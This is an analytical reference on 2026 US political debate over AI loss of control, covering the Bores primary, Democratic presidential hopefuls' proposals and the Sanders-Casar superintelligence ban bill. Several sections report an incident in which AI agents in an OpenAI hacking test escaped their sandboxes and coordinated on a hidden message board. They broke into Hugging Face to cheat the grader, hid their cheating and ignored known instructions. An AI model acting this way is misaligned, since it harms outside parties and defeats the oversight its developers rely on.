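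Neither network has said much in public about AI systems that people cannot stop. Vlasto came closest in an interview for Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, where he portrayed Bores as a tool of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people fear that AI could end humanity. He criticized Bores's associations without addressing whether that fear is justified.

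### Why Bores lost

Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly, by about 39% to 35%. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, had 11%, Nina Schwalbe had 7%, and George Conway had 6%.

Bores's loss is weak evidence that the AI industry beat its critic, though City & State jokingly listed OpenAI among the night's winners. His supporters outspent his opponents by more than two to one, so if money decided the race, it should have helped him. The result is also little evidence of whether voters want AI safety laws, because Lasher was the second sponsor named on the RAISE Act. Lasher also supported a moratorium on data centres and claimed to have the stronger record. He told Dollars & Sense, for its article *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard*, that he was the only candidate who had voted consistently for regulating AI and had no big AI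 company behind him.

Bores's allies thought the attacks had backfired. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Calvin pointed out that the super PAC had not celebrated the result. The attacks probably made Bores better known, but so did $18 million of support, and nobody can use the vote count to separate their effects. Calvin also had an interest in showing other candidates that they could survive such a campaign.

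The money spent in support of Bores may even have lost him votes. Lasher suggested in a June debate that Bores would be beholden to his technology backers, Fortune (2026) reported. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children. Voters who distrusted the whole industry could have preferred him for that reason.

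Endorsements and other issues could explain Lasher's win at least as well as AI does. He had the support of Nadler and Hochul, and he ran on his experience and on housing and affordability, as NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported. In a crowded primary, the backing of the retiring member and the governor could easily be worth four points, even if voters had no opinion on frontier AI, let alone on models that evade control.

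Leading the Future may have cared less about the seat than about deterring other politicians. Molly White, an independent researcher who follows the industry, told WYSU that one junior member would have little influence on legislation, and that a major aim of such spending was to warn other candidates. Bores said in May that House leaders had reportedly advised Democrats in competitive districts to avoid talking about AI because it would attract spending against them. If so, the threat was working before anyone had voted, though it is hard to count the members who kept quiet. Manley still published his detailed page that summer, but he was a challenger with little to lose.

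### Wiener's campaign and a call to slow down

Wiener ran for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. He had a long record in the state senate, especially on housing, so AI was one of several issues for him. But SB 53 gave him a clearer position on loss of control than most candidates for Congress had. The law's opening findings name loss of control, along with hacking and biological attacks, among the catastrophic risks that advanced AI could pose.

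Later in 2026, Wiener and Bores joined Daniel Didech, who wrote the Illinois law, in calling on the leading AI companies to agree on a pace for developing more powerful models until safety research caught up, with outside parties checking compliance. Their appeal, published by Wiener's office as *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, followed reports that OpenAI's agents had got around their safeguards and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act could require such a pact, and the lawmakers asked companies to adopt it voluntarily and at once. They said it would not replace government action. The appeal belongs at step 3 because it names an instrument and gives a rough condition for ending it, but sets no penalty for a company that refuses.

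## How the incidents of summer 2026 moved Democratic presidential hopefuls

The break-in that prompted the three lawmakers' appeal took place in July 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its part in it on 21 July. The incident alone seems to have moved few of the Democrats whom reporters regard as possible 2028 presidential candidates. A month after the disclosure, most of them would not say whether companies should stop building AI that people can't control. By mid-September they were competing to talk about the subject. Most of the new statements came after 8 September, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and several came after 12 September, when the heads of the leading companies called for slower development.

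### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In each task of the test, called ExploitGym, an AI agent had to break a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer as proof. OpenAI used weaker safeguards than it does for its public products, and relied on sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got round both limits through an internal service that supplied software. They left notes for one another in the service and used flaws in it to reach the internet.

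Most of this began as cheating. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck searched other companies' systems for solutions and broke into servers at Hugging Face in the process. Many already had the hidden answer but reasoned that OpenAI's grader would check for further proof. It did not, so the break-in gained them nothing.

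An independent investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). In their written reasoning, agents often noted that hacking real companies was not part of their assignment, but most carried on. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

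It is debatable whether this was a loss of control. The agents certainly acted against their developer's intentions, and OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed", but it is less clear that people could no longer stop them. An internal team had seen some of the message-board activity in late May, but the managers who dealt with an outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the board, and by 8 July the agents had made a new one. OpenAI's monitoring did not trigger an alert until 19 July. That day the company began stopping the test runs, and it later quarantined the model mainly responsible.

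The agents in July were running on OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing, but it took far too long to find out. The agent in the opening example had left an unknown number of copies on rented computers. OpenAI's failure to contain and detect the July agents was serious, but it lost control of them only temporarily, if at all. The incident also doesn't show how the same models would have behaved under normal safeguards.

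Some experts objected to the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the system had done what it was asked and that its way out "was to cheat, basically". He spoke in July, before METR had established how many agents took part. OpenAI's later findings support his view of the motive, but they also show that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords for the group. A company trying to contain a system has much the same problem whether the system is cheating or rebelling.

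The later incidents are less informative. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Breach Hugging Face and Vandalize a Wiki*, reported a second case, on a minor technology site. Vandalising a wiki without permission would be another example of agents exceeding their instructions, but the evidence is weak and gives no reason to think anyone had trouble stopping them.

### Silence in August

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called on the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", an aim he has also pursued in a bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. Axios asked nearly 20 potential Democratic candidates whether they agreed. It published the results on 23 August, a month after OpenAI's disclosure and three days before OpenAI and METR released their full findings. None embraced the call and only one answered the question directly, according to Axios' *2028 Dems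 dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*. About half did not respond, including former Vice President Kamala Harris, California governor Gavin Newsom and former transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg.

This does not mean that they all opposed Sanders. Politicians ignore reporters' questions for many reasons, and a candidate could want strict rules for AI companies without wanting them to stop. Almost nobody criticised him. Former Chicago mayor Rahm Emanuel came closest, saying, "A pause is fine — but then what?" Representative Ro Khanna of California did not address the proposal, but said he had discussed AI with Pope Leo and wanted it to follow the principles of the pope's encyclical. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, thought the hopefuls might be waiting for the midterm results before taking clearer positions.

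They were much more willing to talk about data centres. Senator Mark Kelly's spokesperson said there should be none "in communities that don't want them". Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker pointed to a bill that would make data centres pay their own energy costs, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois had revoked tax breaks for data centres. Emanuel quickly turned to energy in his answer and demanded that large technology companies pay to upgrade the grid.

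Only two of the potential candidates supported any halt to data centre construction. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York was leading a moratorium bill in the House, and Khanna wanted a pause in the presidential swing states of Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Ocasio-Cortez had reached her position gradually. Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025) reported that in December 2025 her spokesperson would not say whether she backed a moratorium. By May she was at a congressional hearing holding up jars of brown water from a Georgia county with a Meta data centre, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026). But her chief of staff declined to comment on Sanders's idea of halting the technology itself.

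That refusal illustrates the difference between a data centre moratorium and a pause on AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on existing computers, so a moratorium on new sites would not have delayed the test or shut down any of them. Over several years, it might limit how many such agents a company could run. A pause on training would apply directly to the next model, even if the company had plenty of computers.

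### A resignation and four companies' warnings

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which he had joined in May after working at OpenAI. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In an X post viewed 176 million times, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and wrote that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He feared that recursive self-improvement would lead to a loss of control over AI.

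Coxon's post is evidence of what one insider believed and what he thought his colleagues believed. Politicians who read it learned that someone who had worked at both companies did not trust either to manage the risk. That may have been easier to understand and repeat than a technical report on a software service. They learned little about whether anyone could stop an existing model, because Coxon did not report a new incident or a failed test.

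Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down and warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon agreed with him. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, even if that meant growing less.

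Amodei's warning was a forecast, and its six months do not end until March 2027. The companies' agreement did not commit any of them to a particular speed. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that by 16 September the industry was already divided over whether to coordinate a slowdown. Stokel-Walker's *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026) recounted that Vice President JD Vance suspected a "Trojan horse". But the calls changed what it meant for Democrats to support slower development, which in August was Sanders's position and a direct challenge to the companies, because in mid-September a candidate could support it by agreeing with the companies' chief executives.

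### The hopefuls respond

The first responses came too early for the chief executives to have caused them. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) quotes a count of at least 22 elected politicians who replied to Coxon's post within 24 hours with calls for legislation. They were two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives, and all but three were Democrats. Five were possible presidential candidates: Pritzker, Kelly, Khanna, Van Hollen and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut.

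The hopefuls then responded in quick succession. Newsom signed two AI bills on 9 September, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia and Buttigieg spoke the following weekend, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania gave a speech on the 17th, and Newsom issued an executive order on the 18th. That day, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026) described them as rushing to show that they took the warnings seriously, while President Trump called the warnings a "HOAX".

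Since August, the hopefuls have gone from saying nothing about loss of control to making proposals, some of which have little to do with it. This change is easy to misread because Axios had asked about one drastic proposal, while Colvin collected whatever the politicians chose to offer. None of the hopefuls in either account came to support Sanders's demand.

Kelly's main proposal was a fund, paid for by AI companies, to support workers affected by AI. He said he would introduce a bill to create it. The fund would not help keep an AI system under control, so it is off the four-step scale. His reply to Coxon, a general call for legislation, reaches step 2.

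Senator Ruben Gallego, also of Arizona, described the danger more directly, calling AI "a true existential threat" and "technology to destroy humanity that could be controlled by not humans". He proposed a Senate select committee on AI, which could hold hearings and prepare bills but could not make a company do anything. That puts him at step 2. Murphy is also at step 2, because he said a regulatory system could solve the problem while letting research continue but gave no details.

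**Khanna** went furthest, calling for a federal agency like those that regulate nuclear power and aviation, criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification, hearings with researchers such as Coxon, and protection for whistleblowers. This reaches step 4 because it has a trigger (release without a certificate), a responsible body and a penalty. However, he presented it as a list in a social media post and did not explain what certification would require. The rule would not have covered the July incident, because the model mainly responsible was for internal research and OpenAI did not intend to release it.

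Khanna's move is notable partly because he represents Silicon Valley. In January, a source at an advocacy group told Axios that his appointment as the senior Democrat on the House committee on China "could be a big win for Nvidia", the chip company. His spokesperson replied that technology leaders in his district had criticised him. By September, he wanted people who release uncertified models to face possible prison time, or at least a criminal record.

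**Ossoff** was running for re-election in a state Trump had won, so he was taking a bigger political risk than most. At a campaign rally he said that a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs", strengthen defences against bioterrorism, demand legislation from Congress and lead the world towards an AI treaty. The bioterrorism defences concern misuse, but inspections and a treaty could both address loss of control, which puts him at step 3. He did not say who would send the inspectors or what they could order a company to do.

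Inspectors could examine models that a company never plans to release, which Khanna's certificates would not cover. But they might still have missed the message board, since OpenAI's own managers missed it with far better access. Ossoff's passage was also partly an attack on Trump, because it described what a better president would do. If Ossoff runs for president, reporters can reasonably treat it as a promise.

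**Newsom** has the longest record because he is the only leading hopeful who has signed laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. In June 2026 the president of the Massachusetts branch of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, dismissed another of his executive orders on AI as "just more research", according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). The two bills Newsom signed the day after Coxon resigned strengthen California's rules on independent assessments and audits of models. The legislature must have passed them before Coxon wrote anything, so the resignation could have affected when Newsom signed them and how much publicity they received, but not their contents.

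Newsom's order of 18 September speeds up a state law on independent oversight and kill switches, so his record in California reaches step 4. He has offered much less at the national level. He said on his podcast that "Washington, D.C. needs to do its job," but he didn't say what that job is. His national position is therefore at step 2, although voters could reasonably expect a President Newsom to copy the laws he signed as governor.

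**Buttigieg** holds no office, so he had no bill to sign or introduce. On NBC's *Meet the Press* on 13 September, he said that "of course" AI poses a threat to humanity, and called for federal regulation like that of nuclear energy or aviation. Aviation regulators can refuse to certify an aircraft or ground one already flying. Buttigieg did not mention these powers. If he wants them applied to AI models, he belongs at step 3, but step 2 is the safer reading.

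**Shapiro** called for federal rules that would require independent, third-party oversight and more transparency, and "prioritize safety above all else". He conceded that the problem needed national and even international leadership. He had already signed an order in Pennsylvania, but it covers the state's own use of generative AI, not whether developers can control their models. He is also at step 2, and could reach step 3 by explaining whether the outside overseers would test models or only read what companies tell them.

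**Ocasio-Cortez** and **Harris** are harder to place. Ocasio-Cortez's firmest commitment is the data centre moratorium, which the scale doesn't cover. She may well be worried about loss of control too. Alex Bores suggested to Colvin that people put all their concerns about AI into the fight against data centres because it is the first time that "AI is meeting democracy". But she would not comment when Axios asked about halting the technology. Harris was vice president when Biden signed his order on AI, which covered models that evade human control, but that was his policy, and she has no known specific proposal of her own for 2028.

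| Hopeful | Measure against loss of control | Backed a halt to data centre building in August | Step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newsom | State laws and an order on audits and kill switches; no detailed federal plan | No | 4 in California, 2 nationally |
| Khanna | Federal agency, certificates before release, criminal penalties | In three states | 4 |
| Ossoff | Inspectors in labs, legislation, a treaty | No | 3 |
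| Buttigieg | Regulation like that of nuclear energy or aviation | No | 2, close to 3 |
| Shapiro | Federal rules for independent oversight | No | 2, close to 3 |
| Ocasio-Cortez | None known | Yes, leads the House bill | Off the scale |
| Harris | None known | No | Not placed |

These positions seem to have changed little between September and December. When Beeton compared the hopefuls on 24 November, he still relied on statements that Khanna, Murphy, Newsom and Buttigieg had made between 9 and 13 September. On 1 December, Stokel-Walker profiled eight leading candidates from both parties, including Newsom, Ocasio-Cortez, Ossoff, Harris and Buttigieg, and thought the front-runners had already drawn clear dividing lines. That is a fair comparison of the two parties, but the Democrats differ from one another mostly in how much detail they have given.

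Potential Democratic candidates' mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases between 1 January and 15 October, according to Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*. The figures come from the research firm Upswing, which analysed nearly 30,000 X posts from 38 accounts belonging to 21 potential candidates, and 3,868 press releases from the 16 who held office. Mills and Curi named Harris and Ocasio-Cortez among those who had increased their commentary on AI.

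However, Upswing counted mentions of technology as a whole, and the most common topics were data centres and school phone bans, so a hopeful could have added a lot to the increase without ever discussing loss of control. Upswing also did the work for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that wants more regulation and benefits if politicians think the issue is popular.

### The contest over the party's 2028 policy

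Because most of the hopefuls have not settled the details, their advisers could have a lot of influence. After losing his Manhattan primary, Bores set up a nonprofit called Who Decides with his former chief of staff, Anna Myers. It launched on 15 September with $10 million and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027, according to Gioino's *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (2026). Even $30 million would be far less than the two rival super PAC networks have raised. Bores plans to work in 11 battleground states through organisations already active there.

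He told Gioino that seven major presidential candidates had been in touch with him since his primary, as had 16 members of Congress in the week after Coxon resigned. All of them were Democrats, though he said he would talk to anyone. This suggests that politicians want advice, but it doesn't show what the seven candidates intend to do with it.

Bores wants the groups that Democrats already trust to agree on "a shared floor of an agenda", rather than handing the party a finished plan himself. He has in mind something like the support for the RAISE Act, which came from 55 organisations with different interests. This could produce a policy that unions, parents' groups and safety researchers would all defend. But it could also leave out loss of control, because the agenda would contain only what every group wants, and more of those groups worry about chatbots in schools than about models that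 evade shutdown. The RAISE Act is some evidence against this, because its broad coalition supported a law about frontier AI.

Other groups are starting from what voters say. Tomorrow Together, which spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who wanted more regulation, announced a research programme in November with an initial budget of $1.1 million, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). One aim is to be ready to act if there is another incident. Maddie Kriger, the group's chief program officer, said there could be "more and worse AI incidents" in the next year. Preparing seems sensible, given that about half the hopefuls had no answer in August.

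The American Innovation Policy Forum, which former Obama and Biden officials launched in July, is trying to define a centre-left position on AI. It planned to hold listening sessions around the country and bring communities' concerns back to Washington, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). People at such meetings are likely to raise nearby data centres or their children's job prospects, and less likely to raise the security of a company's internal tests, where the July incident began. If the forum bases its policy mainly on those sessions, that policy could include little about losing control of AI.

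Guardrails Action has been more confrontational. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the group sent candidates a list of demands and warned that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation. This copies the method of the industry's super PACs. Common Dreams (2026) quoted a complaint in September that it was "wild" for candidates to avoid such an important and popular issue for fear of attack ads.

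Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, complained that too few elected officials were putting workers at the centre of AI policy. But union leaders told Axios in June that they did not support a moratorium on data centres, which their members help to build. A hopeful who follows Ocasio-Cortez on data centres therefore risks a dispute with unions. Proposing certification or inspection of frontier models would probably avoid that dispute, because neither would stop construction work.

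The House Democrats' commission on AI is working on its own plan. Goldstein (2026), in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*, reported that members had received outsized support from the industry, and argued that the money seemed intended to shape the party's response. The donors may have intended that, but the donations don't prove that anyone changed position, because the industry could be supporting members who already agreed with it.

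Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. If her colleagues agree, Khanna, Ossoff and Ocasio-Cortez may have to vote on frontier AI before they can campaign on it. Newsom, Harris and Buttigieg would not, because they have no seats in Congress.

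## Proposals to ban superintelligence and pause frontier AI

In August 2026 most presidential hopefuls avoided saying whether companies should stop building AI that people can't control. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw superintelligence, pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written rules for it, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. The bill specifies triggers, a responsible body and penalties, so it reaches step 4 on the four-step scale. It is much stricter than Khanna's certificates or Manley's safety tests, and it might outlaw far more than superintelligence.

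### From data centres to the technology itself

Six months earlier, Sanders had tried to slow AI down by stopping data centre construction. On 25 March he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez leads in the House. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed laws that prevented AI from displacing workers and shared the industry's wealth with the public. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centres did not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and that affected communities could refuse them.

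In March, Sanders was already quoting arguments for a ban on superintelligence, though he did not propose one. His bill begins with ten entries on prominent people, mostly technology executives. Six of the entries concern jobs, and only Geoffrey Hinton's mentions extinction, citing a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe people out. A second list quotes a question from the 2023 open letter, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", and the later statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

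One of his conditions did concern AI systems themselves. The federal government would have to approve AI products before release, to make sure they did not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". If the future of humanity includes staying in control of AI, this pre-release review is a step 3 commitment. Ocasio-Cortez could claim it too, which would put her on the scale, as a halt to construction alone does not. Her claim would be weak, because the review appears only as a condition for building again, without any description of what the reviewers would test for.

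The moratorium would still have let companies train new models in their existing data centres. In June Sanders proposed a bill to create a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'’* (2026). It was then disclosed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Sanders and Casar cited that incident when they announced their ban on 3 September, three weeks before introducing it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of their AI escaping human control and hacking other companies. It also quoted promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their technology went beyond what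 they could operate safely. Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. These promises are a good argument for some kind of law, because each company decides for itself when its promise applies. They are a weaker argument for a permanent ban, since the companies promised to stop only while they lacked adequate safeguards.

### What the bill would ban

As introduced, the bill would make a system illegal if it met either of two tests for superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A system meets the first test if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

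The performance test would ban a system that outdid people at most mental work, even if it always obeyed and its owner could switch it off instantly, so it does not directly test for loss of control. Sanders told AP, in a report carried by Fortune, that a system smarter than people "could act independently of human control". The case for the performance test depends on that prediction. The takeover test is closer to loss of control, but it measures what a system can do regardless of who gives the orders, so it would also cover an obedient system that a dictator could use.

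Sanders and Casar narrowed the performance test before they introduced the bill. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", along with systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The 23 September text requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains or tasks.

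The difference could decide whether a model is legal. A model only as good as a trained accountant, translator or programmer would probably have been illegal under the September 3 wording but would pass the later performance test. The same is true of a model that beats people at 40% of mental tasks, which is arguably a broad range but not most of them. Under either wording, a lot depends on whether the model is compared with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field.

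The takeover test changed less. The summary covered the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", and the introduced text added destruction. Undermining a government is much easier than disempowering humanity, so a very persuasive propaganda system might meet the test.

The widest prohibition is in a separate clause on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quoted the bill's definition of these as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and the ban on deployment includes use inside the company that built it. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five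 of the six:

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development;
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers;
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

Help with weapons is misuse, since a person would be asking for it. Deception and self-modification are more relevant to loss of control, because a system that can do both is harder to monitor and correct. Automated AI research is the core of recursive self-improvement, a term that *Reason* pointed out the bill uses only once and doesn't define.

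On 3 September the sponsors had not quite decided how to treat such traits. Their summary had the new agency supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, but their press release that day listed systems with such abilities among those they would ban. The bill as introduced is closer to the press release, and that choice greatly widened its scope.

### The pause, the department and the penalties

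Stan reported that the pause would start immediately and cover systems trained on 10^25 or more computing operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order and in the California and New York laws, so the pause would also affect smaller companies and older kinds of model. The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

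The sponsors' summary gives no deadline for either, so the length of the pause would depend heavily on the president, who nominates department heads, and the Senate, which confirms them. A president could shorten the pause by filling the posts quickly and issuing weak rules, or prolong it by leaving a few posts empty.

The cabinet-level department would take scientific advice from a board of AI experts. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. After the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call.

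The Sanders and Casar bill requires review before development, which is earlier than anything Khanna or Manley proposed. Under the bill, OpenAI would have needed an approved charter to build the internal model behind the July break-in. Khanna's certificates would not have covered that model. The bill would also have made it illegal to use the model inside the company if it displayed any of the listed traits.

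Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, explained as a court order dissolving the company. He contrasted this with the European Union's AI Act, which caps fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, which a large company could treat as a cost of doing business.

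The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, Reason reported. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. This complicates safety testing. The test in which OpenAI's agents escaped was meant to measure how well they could hack, and hacking is one of the listed traits. A company that ran such a test under this bill would be looking for evidence against itself, but a prosecutor might call it reckless not to test. The sponsors could fix this fairly easily by protecting companies that test promptly and report what they find.

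The last part of the bill would require the department to work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. In their summary, the sponsors also mentioned export controls and coordination with allies.

### Applying the bill to a leading model

Reason and Ganglani disagree about whether the bill would outlaw AI that already exists, but they are mostly writing about different clauses. Reason focuses on the precursor traits and says the bill would, because its own sponsors wrote that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Ganglani focuses on the definition of superintelligence itself and says that no current model meets it.

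Ganglani wrote in October that the best language models still fail tasks a competent intern can handle. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a system could fail many such tasks and still beat people at most others, which is all the performance test requires. To settle whether a system passes, someone would have to list mental tasks and decide how much each one counts.

The evidence on automated research is firmer. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Reason. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. In ordinary English that is a great acceleration, but a defence lawyer might reply that the improvement came from Anthropic's researchers and their computers, and that the model was only one of their tools.

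Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that during the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

The table applies each part of the bill to a leading general-purpose model of late 2026. The judgements are this reference's own.

| Part of the bill | Would a leading model meet it? | Evidence that would decide |
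| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks (3 September) | Probably | Scores beside those of trained people in many fields |
| Exceeds humans in most tasks (23 September) | Arguable | An agreed list of tasks, and a choice between average adults and specialists |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity | Nothing public shows it | Indirect tests only, such as hacking, evading shutdown and gaining resources |
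| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | Probably | The developer's pace of progress with and without AI help |
| Gets around restrictions to hack | Yes, if it is like OpenAI's July model | Tests in isolation, and incident records |
| Deceives humans | Probably | Whether one documented case is enough, or a court wants a pattern |
| Helps to design weapons | Arguable | Trials comparing people who have the model with people who don't |
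| Modifies its own functions | Depends on the reading | Whether editing its own instructions counts, or only retraining itself |
| 10^25 training operations | Almost certainly | The developer's training records |

Because one precursor trait is enough, the model would probably be illegal regardless of any decision about superintelligence. The ban on these traits is also permanent, so the end of the pause would not make the model legal. The company would have to remove the trait before it could get a charter, which could be costly. Much of AI research is programming, so a model that could no longer help with that research might also program poorly, and many customers pay for that ability.

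The sponsors' section-by-section summary supports a milder reading. According to Stan, it calls self-modification a "warning sign to watch for", which suggests monitoring more than prohibition. The department might also write rules that limit each trait to its dangerous forms. But a company's lawyers would look first at the wording of the ban, which applies to possession.

### Objections and replies

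Reason's objection is therefore largely right about the text as introduced. Casar has answered part of it by saying that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to the technology's "medical breakthroughs". A small, specialised medical model could probably continue. A large general model that helps chemists look for new drugs might not, because it could also help design a chemical weapon.

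Supporters have a more general reply to complaints about definitions. A Resistbot petition, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as pointing out that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. The petition adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This is a sensible answer to the complaint that superintelligence is vague, and the advisory board would supply the experts. It is less satisfactory when the penalty is prison, because people need to know beforehand what the law forbids. It also doesn't address Reason's main objection, that the precursor clause is too broad.

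A second dispute is about China. President Trump describes AI as a race, and told the United Nations the day before the bill was introduced that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". On this view, a country that pauses lets another win. Casar told Roll Call and other reporters that some people in the technology industry objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His recorded answer gave a reason to regulate American companies but did not address China. He said that letting companies make voluntary commitments, based on their own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry".

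The sponsors' better answer is in the bill, which pairs the pause with a duty to seek agreements abroad. Sanders also urged Trump to discuss a ban with President Xi Jinping, who was in Washington that week. The heads of two leading laboratories had already offered conditional support for a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would back one if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said something similar in February, according to another press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill, however, would start the pause at once, before any other country had agreed to anything.

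Sanders's March bill had gone further in putting pressure on other countries. It would ban exports of chips and other computer hardware for AI data centres or large-scale AI training to any country without laws comparable to those he wanted for the United States. Few countries, if any, have comparable laws on pre-release approval, job displacement, electricity bills and union labour, so the ban would cut off allies as well as China. Some allies might then start making their own chips or buying Chinese ones.

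How much a pause would set the United States back depends partly on its length. Trump said that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If so, it might keep its lead through a pause of a few months, but the bill sets no limit on the pause's length. The deeper disagreement is over whether a country that builds superintelligence first could control it. If it could, giving up the lead would be a serious loss. If nobody could, as Sanders fears, no country would gain by building it first, and every country would have a reason to stop. The evidence so far doesn't settle this, because no existing system is clearly superintelligent.

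Even countries that wanted to stop would need to know that others had stopped too. The sponsors' summary mentions agreements, coordination and export controls, but no method for checking whether another country is complying. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which helps inspectors find the sites. Finding out what a model can do is harder. A developer could copy a finished model onto other computers, or train a capable one with fewer than 10^25 operations as methods improved, and a model that deceives people might hide its abilities during a test.

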